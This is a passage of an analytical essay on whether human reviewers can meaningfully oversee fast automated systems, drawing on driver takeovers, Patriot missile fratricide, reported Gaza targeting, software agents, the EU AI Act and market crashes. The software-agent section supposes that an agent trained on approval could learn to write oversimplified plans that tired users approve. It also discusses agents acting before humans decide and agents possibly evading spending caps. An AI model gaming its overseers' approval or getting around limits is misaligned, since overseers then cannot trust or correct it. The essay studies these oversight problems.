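A minimum review time protects people only if reviewers can use it to change what the machine does. Supporters of contemporaneous control think reviewers can, given decent equipment and enough staff, while critics think this is already impossible in many systems. The evidence from cars, air defence, military targeting and software is mixed.

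### Taking back the wheel

Researchers have measured this most thoroughly in driving. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may watch a film until the car signals her to take over. Her takeover time runs from that signal to her first deliberate action, usually defined as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on the subject. In one analysis they cite, covering 520 cases, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeovers reported by four car manufacturers were faster, averaging about 1.1 seconds. A minority of drivers tend to take much longer than the rest, so a car that gave everyone the average time would give many drivers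 too little.

A driver who intervenes has to react and then bring the car under control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports a simulator experiment in which 30 people drove through 18 scenarios and took 3.12 seconds to react on average. Their reaction time hardly depended on visibility, how closely they were following the car ahead or that car's acceleration, but the last two did affect how long they then took to bring their own car under control.

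Giving drivers more time helps up to a point. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers go better when the car allows more time than the driver needs, but worse when it allows far too much, partly because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They suggest that the car should predict how long this driver will need and add a margin:

time allowed = predicted takeover time + buffer.

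If the car estimates that a driver who is reading needs five seconds, and adds three, it has to detect the problem eight seconds ahead. At 108 kilometres an hour, that is 240 metres away.

Some cars give drivers far less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real vehicles in situations their steering systems couldn't handle. One issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Half a second is about a fifth of the average takeover time. A driver watching the road might notice the drift before the warning, but one relying on the warning would almost certainly be too late.

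Drivers often notice trouble for themselves. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers on ordinary roads by 364 drivers, who were using systems that steer and control speed but require the driver to watch the road throughout. They excluded takeovers for planned manoeuvres, such as turning or changing lanes, which left 6,206. When drivers took over by braking or steering, they began before the system had switched off in 65.6 per cent of cases.

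Acting early did not always end the danger at once. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it by 5 metres a second has a time to collision of four seconds. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

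The recordings show that a person who intervenes needs time for the intervention to work, as well as time to begin it. They don't show that the handover made the situation more dangerous, because the gap was already closing and might have shrunk further if the system had stayed on. They also include only drivers who took over, so they can't show how often drivers should have taken over but didn't.

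### Feeling in control while reacting late

If drivers could tell whether they were able to intervene, designers could ask them. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared what drivers did with how much control they felt they had. They based their questions on the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed for designers.

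Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 drove along a simulated country road at 50 kilometres an hour, overtaking slower traffic. In each of eight automated trials, the car steered towards a motorcycle without warning and would hit it unless the driver intervened. In half of these trials, the driver and the computer steered together, each pushing on the same wheel. In the rest, the computer steered alone until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to take over.

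Drivers reacted sooner and stayed further from a collision when they shared the steering with the car. But slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of having enough control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that drivers who react late have to make a bigger correction, which may make them feel more in control. Drivers also felt that the car understood them better when its steering conflicted less with theirs, although it was following a recorded path and could not adapt to them.

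George and colleagues call their results preliminary. Their volunteers were young people from one university community. They knew the system might fail, and it did fail in every automated trial. If the reaction-time result holds up, a manufacturer can't use drivers' confidence as evidence that they would intervene in time.

### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate of such mistakes at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements. That percentage comes from very few cases. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles, which together with the two aircraft makes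 eleven engagements.

The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to a summary from the UK Ministry of Defence. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry into the loss of the aircraft concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

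A minute is more than 20 times the average driver's takeover time, so the Patriot crew could have held their fire. But they had little reason to think they should. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the transmitter meant to identify the Tornado as friendly had probably lost power, though it seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working. The Patriot crew were also monitoring up to 50 tracks on their screens, according to another FlightGlobal report. And if the object had been a missile, waiting could have got them killed.

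The defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin 2004). The inquiry also criticised choices that people had made long before that minute. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the known threat from Iraq, and the rules of engagement didn't adequately protect friendly aircraft. The battery was in "autonomous mode", which related to its communications equipment and doesn't mean that it fired by itself.

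The ministry's summary describes the crew as fully trained and FlightGlobal describes them as newly trained, which could both be true. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing on a wider training problem. For 12 years, the army had trained Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

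The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also reviewed Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. A crew with more authority but the same misleading screen might therefore have made the same mistake, unless their training had also encouraged them to wait.

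Both sides of the argument can use this case. The broad criteria were a failure of advance control, and narrower ones might have prevented the shooting without anyone having to think quickly. But even after the broad criteria had failed, the crew could probably have saved the Tornado by delaying fire.

### Twenty seconds a target

In the Gaza reports, reviewers were short of time although no missile was incoming. The reports name three Israeli systems, Habsora ("the Gospel"), Lavender and Where's Daddy. The anonymous source who spoke of about 20 seconds per target was describing people Lavender had marked. According to Amoroso and colleagues, the magazines also reported that Lavender was known to be wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to a militant group, or none.

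The Israeli army disputed this account in a statement that the *Guardian* published in April 2024. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Officers could still have made 20-second checks if they ignored that rule or applied it loosely. Only records of what reviewers opened and how long they spent could show whether they did, and neither the magazines nor the army's statement included any.

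In an eight-hour day, one reviewer can check 1,440 targets at 20 seconds each, or 48 at ten minutes each. An army would need 30 reviewers to spend ten minutes on each of 1,440 targets, but only about two to do the same for 100 targets a day, the output that one source reported. If those 100 targets were the whole workload, a shortage of staff could hardly explain a 20-second check. However, the 20-second and 100-target figures come from separate articles, and the lists from Lavender may have been much longer.

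Slower review is not always safer. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 per cent of items are wrong and that a reviewer never rejects a correct one. She catches 30 per cent of the mistakes if she spends 20 seconds on each item, and 80 per cent if she spends ten minutes.

| | 20 seconds each | Ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed in a day | 1,440 | 48 |
| Mistakes among them | 144 | About 5 |
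| Mistakes she catches | 43 | About 4 |
| Mistakes that get through if unreviewed items wait | 101 | About 1 |
| Mistakes that get through if all 1,440 go ahead | 101 | About 140 |

The slow reviewer does far better if nothing can go ahead without her approval, but the fast reviewer stops more mistakes if unreviewed items go ahead anyway. A rule that sets a minimum review time therefore also has to specify what happens to unreviewed items.

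### How a quota feeds automation bias

A reviewer in a hurry tends to accept what the machine recommends, and an organisation can create the hurry. Suppose ten reviewers each handle 48 items a day, and a new program raises the total from 480 to 4,800. If their commander wants every item reviewed that day, the time per item falls from ten minutes to one. Opening the original photographs and messages takes longer than a minute, so reviewers begin to rely on the program's summary.

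Amoroso and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work and, like Schwarz, expect people in a hurry to overlook missing evidence. The recommendation is on the screen, while the evidence against it may be in a file that nobody has opened. The recommendation also acts as an anchor, keeping a reviewer's own estimate closer to it than if she had formed a view first.

Incentives also encourage reviewers to approve targets. To reject a target, a reviewer has to find a reason, which takes time she could have spent approving several others. If superiors judge her by the number she approves, each careful check counts against her. She may also expect more personal blame for wrongly overruling the program than for wrongly following it. Once reviewers approve nearly everything, their superiors may conclude that the program is accurate and raise the quota again.

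A short review can also change the question the reviewer answers. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support programs may reduce the legal test of excessive civilian harm to arithmetic. A commander with 20 seconds can check whether estimated civilian deaths are below a permitted maximum, but she can hardly consider whether killing this particular man would achieve enough to justify any of them. Dorsey adds that armies tend to treat errors in such programs as harmless because they expect a person to correct them later. This expectation makes everyone else less careful, even when the reviewer is too rushed to be more careful herself.

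Researchers have tested automation bias in experiments in aviation and other fields where people have to act quickly. For military decision-support systems, Amoroso and colleagues cite only anecdotal evidence. There is good reason to expect quotas to make the bias worse in targeting, but no one has measured by how much.

### People supervising software agents

AI agents are programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running tests, with little direction from a person. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. Agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, and users who have approved many harmless requests stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Even experienced developers take shortcuts by assuming that an agent will do what its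 plan says, or that code is correct because it has passed its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues connect this to a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to take over in rare, difficult cases. The Patriot officers' lost skills seem to be an example. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent trained on people's approval could learn to write confident, oversimplified plans if tired users approve whatever is easy to skim.

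One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned not to trust every search result. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people can judge a search result before acting on it, whereas an agent takes actions itself. This is a good reply when an agent acts without waiting for approval, but weaker when it has to stop for it. Their paper is a review and an argument, not a new experiment. Some of the evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own experience, and some from tasks such as writing essays, so it is still unknown how quickly people who supervise agents lose their skills.

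Better displays can make supervision faster. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a test in which eight people answered questions about what an agent had done. They averaged 90 seconds per question with a new display and 145 with an existing one, although low accuracy with the existing display makes the comparison less certain. At those rates, a supervisor could answer 320 questions in an eight-hour day instead of about 200. If her employer then doubled the number of agents, she would have less time for each.

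A clear display also doesn't make software agents wait for a person. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a team of agents writes its own working rules, and compares two interfaces for letting a person join the team. In one, an assistant program helped the person, but she still had to make sense of the agents' tasks, reviews and rules. In the other, the assistant summarised these and brought her only what needed her attention, with the evidence available on request.

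Four members of the research team who had not helped to design the system tried both and consistently found the second easier to follow. But the agents kept working while the testers read or thought, and sometimes another agent with enough authority settled a question before the tester had answered it. In those cases the testers understood the question but were too late to decide it, which is the problem Wiener predicted in 1960.

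Pausing the agents solved this but delayed the work. If a person needs ten minutes for each decision and the whole team waits for her, a team that raises 12 decisions a day loses two hours, and one that raises 48 loses a full eight-hour day. Du and colleagues suggest that agents could wait before irreversible actions and continue with reversible work. The evidence is thin, because only four insiders tried their colleagues' system and the paper gives no timings. But the paper does identify a problem that a test like the one in *AgentGUI* would miss, because the eight people in that test answered questions about work that an agent had already finished.

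### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong;
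- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

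These duties don't apply yet. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date is for systems with listed uses, such as hiring, and the later one is for systems built into regulated products. The Act doesn't cover purely military systems, so it would not have applied to the Patriot crews or to the reviewers in Gaza. Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk, so Article 14 will not apply to them either.

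Article 14 does not set a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of decisions per person. A company could train a reviewer about automation bias, give her a button that rejects the program's advice, and then send her 1,440 job applications a day. She would have all the powers the article lists but, in practice, not enough time to use them. A regulator could reasonably call this ineffective oversight, but the company could reply that the law sets no numerical limit. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to AI agents, because it relies on people to supervise systems meant to work largely without them.

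### Where better design would help

The cases differ in whether a person could intervene if someone changed the equipment, the workload or the orders.

| Case | Time available | Time a person needs | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single high-frequency trade | About ten microseconds | A quarter of a second just to press a button | Only limits set beforehand |
| A late warning from a car leaving its lane | About half a second | 2.72 seconds on average | An earlier warning, or a car that stays in its lane by itself |
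| The Patriot crew and the Tornado | About one minute | Unknown, and dependent on what the crew can find out | Narrower criteria, reliable identification, training in when to wait |
| Target review in Gaza, as reported | About 20 seconds | Long enough to open and weigh the evidence | Fewer targets, more reviewers, no quota |
| A software agent at work | Until its next irreversible step | About 90 seconds to answer one question about its work | A pause before irreversible steps, clearer summaries |

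People can't react in time in the first two cases as they stand, but a better interface could help in every case except the trade. The car's designers could give the driver several seconds if its sensors recognised the problem sooner. If they can't do that, they should not rely on her to save the car. More staff would help most in Gaza, because reviewers can divide a list between them. Extra staff would help less in a Patriot battery, where ten people looking at the same misleading track might all believe it.

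### An experiment with planted errors

Believers in contemporaneous control need to show that more time makes people better at catching mistakes, because it might not. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether overseers are still paying attention by planting known errors in a system's output and counting how many they catch. Researchers could turn this into an experiment by randomly assigning reviewers to spend 20 seconds, one minute or ten minutes on each item. They could also vary whether reviewers have a daily quota and whether they see the original evidence or only the program's summary.

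The researchers would count both the errors reviewers caught and the correct items they rejected, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. If extra time helped only the people who could see the evidence, the main obstacle would be what reviewers can know, as Schwarz argued about weapons that rely on machine learning. If a quota wiped out the benefit of ten minutes, organisations would have to change incentives as well as timetables. If no reviewers did better with ten minutes than with 20 seconds, the critics would be right about that kind of decision, and the money would be better spent on advance limits.

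An experiment to test Mitchell and colleagues' claim that oversight weakens the overseer's skill would have to run for months. Some reviewers would only check the program's work, while others would also do part of the job themselves each week. A steeper decline in skill among those who only checked would support the claim. For software agents, researchers could also compare a team that pauses for a person's answer at every decision with one that pauses only before irreversible steps, and record how often the answer comes too late.

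Reviewers who know about planted errors may learn to recognise them and miss the real ones, so the best test material would be real past mistakes mixed in with ordinary work. An air defence test, for example, could replay the Tornado's approach among dozens of other tracks to see whether a crew with better training and the same minute to decide would wait. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use the results to monitor staff.

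## Do instructions given beforehand hold when fast systems interact?

When more time would not help a reviewer, people have to rely on limits set in advance, and whoever sets them must foresee what the system will encounter. Wood's commander can keep an anti-tank weapon away from farmland because bulldozers behave the same way whether or not the weapon is there, and Devitt's commander can rehearse a mission in simulation. Foresight is much harder when a system will encounter other automated systems, which react to it and follow instructions its owner has never seen. *A new sociology of humans and machines*, a review of research on how humans and machines interact in groups, says that nobody can deduce the collective result from human or machine behaviour alone.

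Markets are the best place to test this because many preset programs trade with one another there, and exchanges record the programs' activity in detail.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC, which regulates share trading, and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) gave the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives an edited summary.

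Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. By mid-afternoon, standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies, had shrunk by 55 per cent since the morning. A mutual fund company then decided to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it held. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

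| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders are among the first buyers and build up about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts. The price falls by about 3 per cent. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, many with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 per cent. |
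| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers pause trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise. |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices. |

The 9 per cent rule makes a seller go slowly in a quiet market and lets her sell faster when there seem to be plenty of buyers. It failed because high volume no longer meant that there were buyers. Suppose 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until the volume doubles, the program sells 9,000, although nobody new wants to hold the contracts.

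The fast traders typically limit themselves to holding three or four thousand contracts at a time, which keeps each firm's possible losses small. On 6 May, this limit also gave them a reason to sell into a falling market.

The fund company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, using some manual orders and several programs that accounted for price and time as well as volume. In that earlier sale, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. The comparison isn't exact because the market on 6 May was already under stress, but a program with a minimum price would have stopped selling when the price fell below it.

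### Pauses that worked and pauses that didn't

According to CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, the E-Mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause. The gap between the best prices for buying and selling widened to 26 times its usual size, and Duffy (2010) told the Senate that this lasted less than a millisecond. Nobody could have noticed it and stopped trading by hand. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011).

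The five-second pause was hardly long enough for a person to work out what had gone wrong, so it probably helped mainly by letting new buy orders build up while nobody could sell. The timing is good evidence that the pause caused the recovery, though one event can't prove it.

Trading in individual shares then got worse. Many firms had set their programs to stop if prices moved too far, so that people could check whether the data were wrong or a disaster had happened. These programs stopped at about 2:45. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but they couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume and had to concentrate on a few shares. Others left the market.

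With so many buyers gone, some orders to sell at any price were matched only with "stub quotes", offers to buy for as little as one cent that dealers post because they must quote a price. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

The Chicago pause stopped buyers and sellers at the same time. When firms paused separately, they withdrew their offers to buy while other people's orders to sell kept arriving. Each firm had taken a sensible precaution, but it could not know how many others had taken the same one.

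### Years of explanations

The regulators took nearly five months to explain about half an hour of trading on 6 May 2010. They published preliminary findings on 18 May and their final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Compliance Week reported that in the preliminary findings they had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, and had left six main lines of inquiry open.

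In 2010 the market data company Nanex offered a different explanation from the regulators', blaming a flood of quotes and delays in the price feeds. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports that Nanex also found that the fund's program had waited for buyers to accept its offers and had made most of its sales after the price hit bottom. The regulators' figures give this some support. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold the other 40,000 or so around or after the low. The regulators replied to one part of Nanex's theory, saying that data delays were not the main cause. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry remained unconvinced by the official account.

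Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in 2011 that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not start it. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 traders as high-frequency. Their slides, *The Flash Crash*, show that about 5.1 million E-Minis changed hands that day, so the fund's order was about 1.5 per cent of the total. The *Journal of Finance* published the work as an article in 2017.

On 21 April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the US Department of Justice charged another suspect, the trader Navinder Singh Sarao, with 22 criminal counts. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the charges included "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel.

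Several of these explanations could be partly true, since a large sale does more damage if other orders are fake or price data arrive late. Experts with full records couldn't agree for years on which combination mattered, so the fund's managers could hardly have predicted it at 2:31. They didn't need to, because a minimum price would have protected them against a sudden fall whatever its cause.

### Price jumps that last less than a second

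Much smaller crashes happen far more often. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argued in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* that these crashes mark a new kind of market behaviour in which people can no longer intervene. An earlier version of the study found 18,520 such events between 2006 and 2011, or roughly a dozen per trading day. An event counted if a share's price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent in total, all within 1.5 seconds.

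Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of price changes lasting longer than about a second followed a power law, meaning that doubling the size of a change makes it rarer by a fixed factor. The pattern broke down once they included falls shorter than about 650 milliseconds or rises shorter than about 950. Because people need about that long to notice and act, the researchers concluded that only machines set prices at shorter timescales.

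Their model explains why machines alone might produce more jumps. Each trader chooses a strategy by looking at the last *m* price movements, recorded simply as up or down. For *N* traders,

strategies available per trader = 2^(m+1) ÷ N.

Very fast programs have to be simple, so they presumably use little price history. If 160 traders look at the last three price movements, the model has only 16 strategies, or ten traders for each. Many of them will buy or sell at the same moment without having planned to. If they look at nine movements, there are 1,024 strategies and few traders share one. Price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders when many share a strategy, but only with the square root of that number when few do, because many of their actions then cancel out.

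The argument is weakest where it moves from the model to the real market. The price data don't show who traded, and Johnson and colleagues accept that other explanations might fit. They doubted that a regulation for falling prices caused the sudden price changes, because sudden rises were about as common as sudden falls. That reasoning doesn't exclude a regulation that applies in both directions.

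Golub and colleagues blame a rule of the latter kind. American regulations require traders to respect the best price on each exchange, but not the next-best prices behind it. Suppose exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $10.00. Behind that buyer, A has only scattered bids down to $9.80, while B has buyers for 5,000 shares at $9.99. A trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares can use an "intermarket sweep order" to send 100 shares to B and the rest to A. The price on A then falls by 2 per cent, although buyers on B would have paid $9.99.

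Golub and colleagues studied 5,140 events from four especially turbulent months. In 68 per cent of them, the trades carried the mark of a sweep order. In another 5 per cent, an exchange's own routing had a similar effect, and the researchers couldn't classify the remaining 28 per cent. In one example from October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 per cent in under 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. All but the first of the 58 trades carried the sweep-order mark.

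This is good evidence that the rule matters, but it doesn't rule out crowding, because several programs sending sweep orders at once would look the same in the data as one large order. Golub and colleagues themselves suspect high-frequency traders, since ordinary investors can't send such orders.

In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) suggest a simpler cause. They think traders briefly cancel so many offers that a modest order can move the price a long way. Either a person or a program could set this off. Among 100 heavily traded shares, they found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events came on a single day, 28 January, nearly all of them in American Airlines. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, and the biggest jumps came with relatively little trading. They couldn't confirm their explanation because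 they lacked full records of standing orders, but it fits the evidence better than one that depends on machines reacting to each other.

Crowding, sweep orders and cancelled offers call for different remedies. Johnson and colleagues suggest adding traders with different strategies, whereas Golub and colleagues suggest that regulators consider banning sweep orders. In all three cases, though, the offers a programmer saw when testing a trading program may disappear a moment before it trades.

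### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The American broker Knight Capital had far more time on 1 August 2012 but still lost over $460 million. The regulator's order, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight was installing new code in a system that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so the same instruction started the new function on seven servers and the old one on the eighth.

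Power Peg was originally designed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted those shares and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders long after it should have stopped. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second.

From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30, because Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

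Senior staff saw a huge position building up as soon as trading began. But the account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one had come from, and the monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while the system was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to make the same mistake as the eighth.

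Knight's failure lasted 45 minutes, while the Patriot crew had one minute to decide about the Tornado. Speed made Knight's mistake expensive, but it doesn't explain why staff who noticed the trouble early couldn't find the cause in time.

Knight's staff needed much less understanding to disconnect the system than to repair it. The SEC criticised Knight for giving them no clear guidance on when to disconnect. It also found that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop new orders. Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion. If these had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic stop at the limit would have worked even if nobody knew that Power Peg existed.

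Knight also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when a system used test data in live trading and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Why some accidents are hard to foresee

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained accidents of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He used "interactive complexity" to mean that parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. Knight's reused setting and misplaced counter are a good example, because each was harmless without the other. He used "tight coupling" to mean that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that there is little chance to stop or correct anything in between.

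A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can anticipate most of the ways it could fail. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people can usually fix a problem in one department before it spreads. Perrow thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants, would eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators were. He called these accidents "normal" because the system's structure produces them, not because they are frequent. He also warned that safety devices can add to the complexity, as the trading firms' separate pauses did on 6 May.

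*Machine Failing* (2024), which examines how flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents, describes a long debate between supporters of Perrow's theory and supporters of the theory of high-reliability organisations, who think that well-run organisations can operate dangerous systems safely through training, backups and careful attention to small errors. The Knight disaster offers evidence for both sides. Nobody at the firm had foreseen how the old and new code would interact, but the SEC thought that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the disaster. Perrow's theory is also hard to disprove because it doesn't say how long a complex system can run before it fails, so a safe record might just mean that the accident hasn't happened yet.

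### The conjecture of a flash war

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the American think tank CNAS, applies Perrow's ideas to weapons in the CNAS report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. In Foreign Policy (2018), he warned of a "flash war", in which autonomous systems on opposing sides set off a conflict as fast as trading programs set off a crash.

For example, two rival states might send armed drones to patrol the same strait, each programmed to answer any hostile act with a slightly stronger one. One drone mistakes a radio fault for jamming and jams the other side, which fires a warning shot. If each response takes two seconds, the two sides can escalate ten times in 20 seconds, before either commander has understood the first report.

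A flash war is a conjecture, since none has happened, but there are reasons to take it seriously. Rival armies keep their programs secret, so they can't test them together, and each will try to deceive the other's sensors. Scharre also points out that battlefields have no circuit breakers like those in markets. But drones run out of ammunition and need time to reach their targets, while a trading program can send millions of orders without moving. Governments also have strong reasons not to let a patrol start a war by itself. A flash war seems more plausible in cyberspace, where attacks don't have to travel physically.

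Defense One (2015) suggests a "human circuit breaker". Its example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of an American missile attack was false and didn't pass it on. His case shows that a person can stop a disaster if he has time to doubt the machine. The flash crash supports the proposal less, because an automatic pause stopped the E-Mini's fall after half a second, too fast for a person to act.

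The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law instead proposes automatic limits on military AI that would take effect when fighting became too intense. Such limits could act in time, but a side that paused alone might leave itself open to attack. An enemy who knew the threshold could also trigger the pause on purpose.

### Which limits worked

The limits that worked, or would have worked, in these cases depended on a simple quantity that a computer could measure, such as a price or the size of a position. Nobody had to predict why the limit would be needed. Narrowing what a system can do helps in the same way. If Knight had deleted the Power Peg code when the firm stopped using it, no wrong setting could have switched it on.

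A limit also has to cover the right part of the system and take effect automatically. Knight had a rule that kept the prices of its orders within 9.5 per cent of the market price, but it didn't apply to the orders that went wrong, because they had arrived before the market opened. The American stock market had market-wide circuit breakers in May 2010, but prices didn't fall far enough to trigger them. Regulators therefore added a five-minute pause in trading for any covered share that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the new rules proved inadequate on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of their holdings.

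An exchange can slow all its members at once, with a pause or a batch auction, and can cancel trades the same evening. An army can't undo an explosion, but it can limit its own side's actions without the enemy's agreement. If a patrol carries eight missiles and can't call for more, it can fire at most eight by mistake, however badly its programs interact with the enemy's. This cap doesn't limit how the enemy responds.

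### What would show that limits are enough outside markets

The most useful test for weapons would be an exercise in which separate teams build the opposing systems without seeing each other's instructions. A single team writing both sides would already know how they were likely to interact. An independent group should then introduce faults and surprises, such as a lost signal or a civilian ship. Researchers could run the same encounters with no limits, with one side pausing, with both sides pausing, and with a cap on the number of shots. They would record how often the fighting went further than either commander had authorised, and whether pausing put a side at a disadvantage.

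They would need a great many runs. If *n* independent trials pass without a failure, statisticians can say with about 95 per cent confidence that

chance of failure per trial < 3 ÷ n.

After 300 successful encounters, the chance of failure could therefore still be as high as 1 per cent. To show that it is below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 successes in a row. They could run that many encounters in a simulator but not in live exercises, and the result would apply only to real encounters that resembled the simulated ones.

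Records from real patrols would help show whether the simulations were realistic, especially if armed forces reported every time a limit took effect and every time one should have but didn't. But rivals are unlikely to share such records fully. Companies could gather better evidence about software agents by letting agents from different firms deal with each other using small sums of money. If spending caps held through thousands of deliberately introduced faults, and the agents didn't get around them by splitting large purchases into small ones, that would be good evidence for using the same caps with larger sums.

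## Can understanding after the event restore responsibility?

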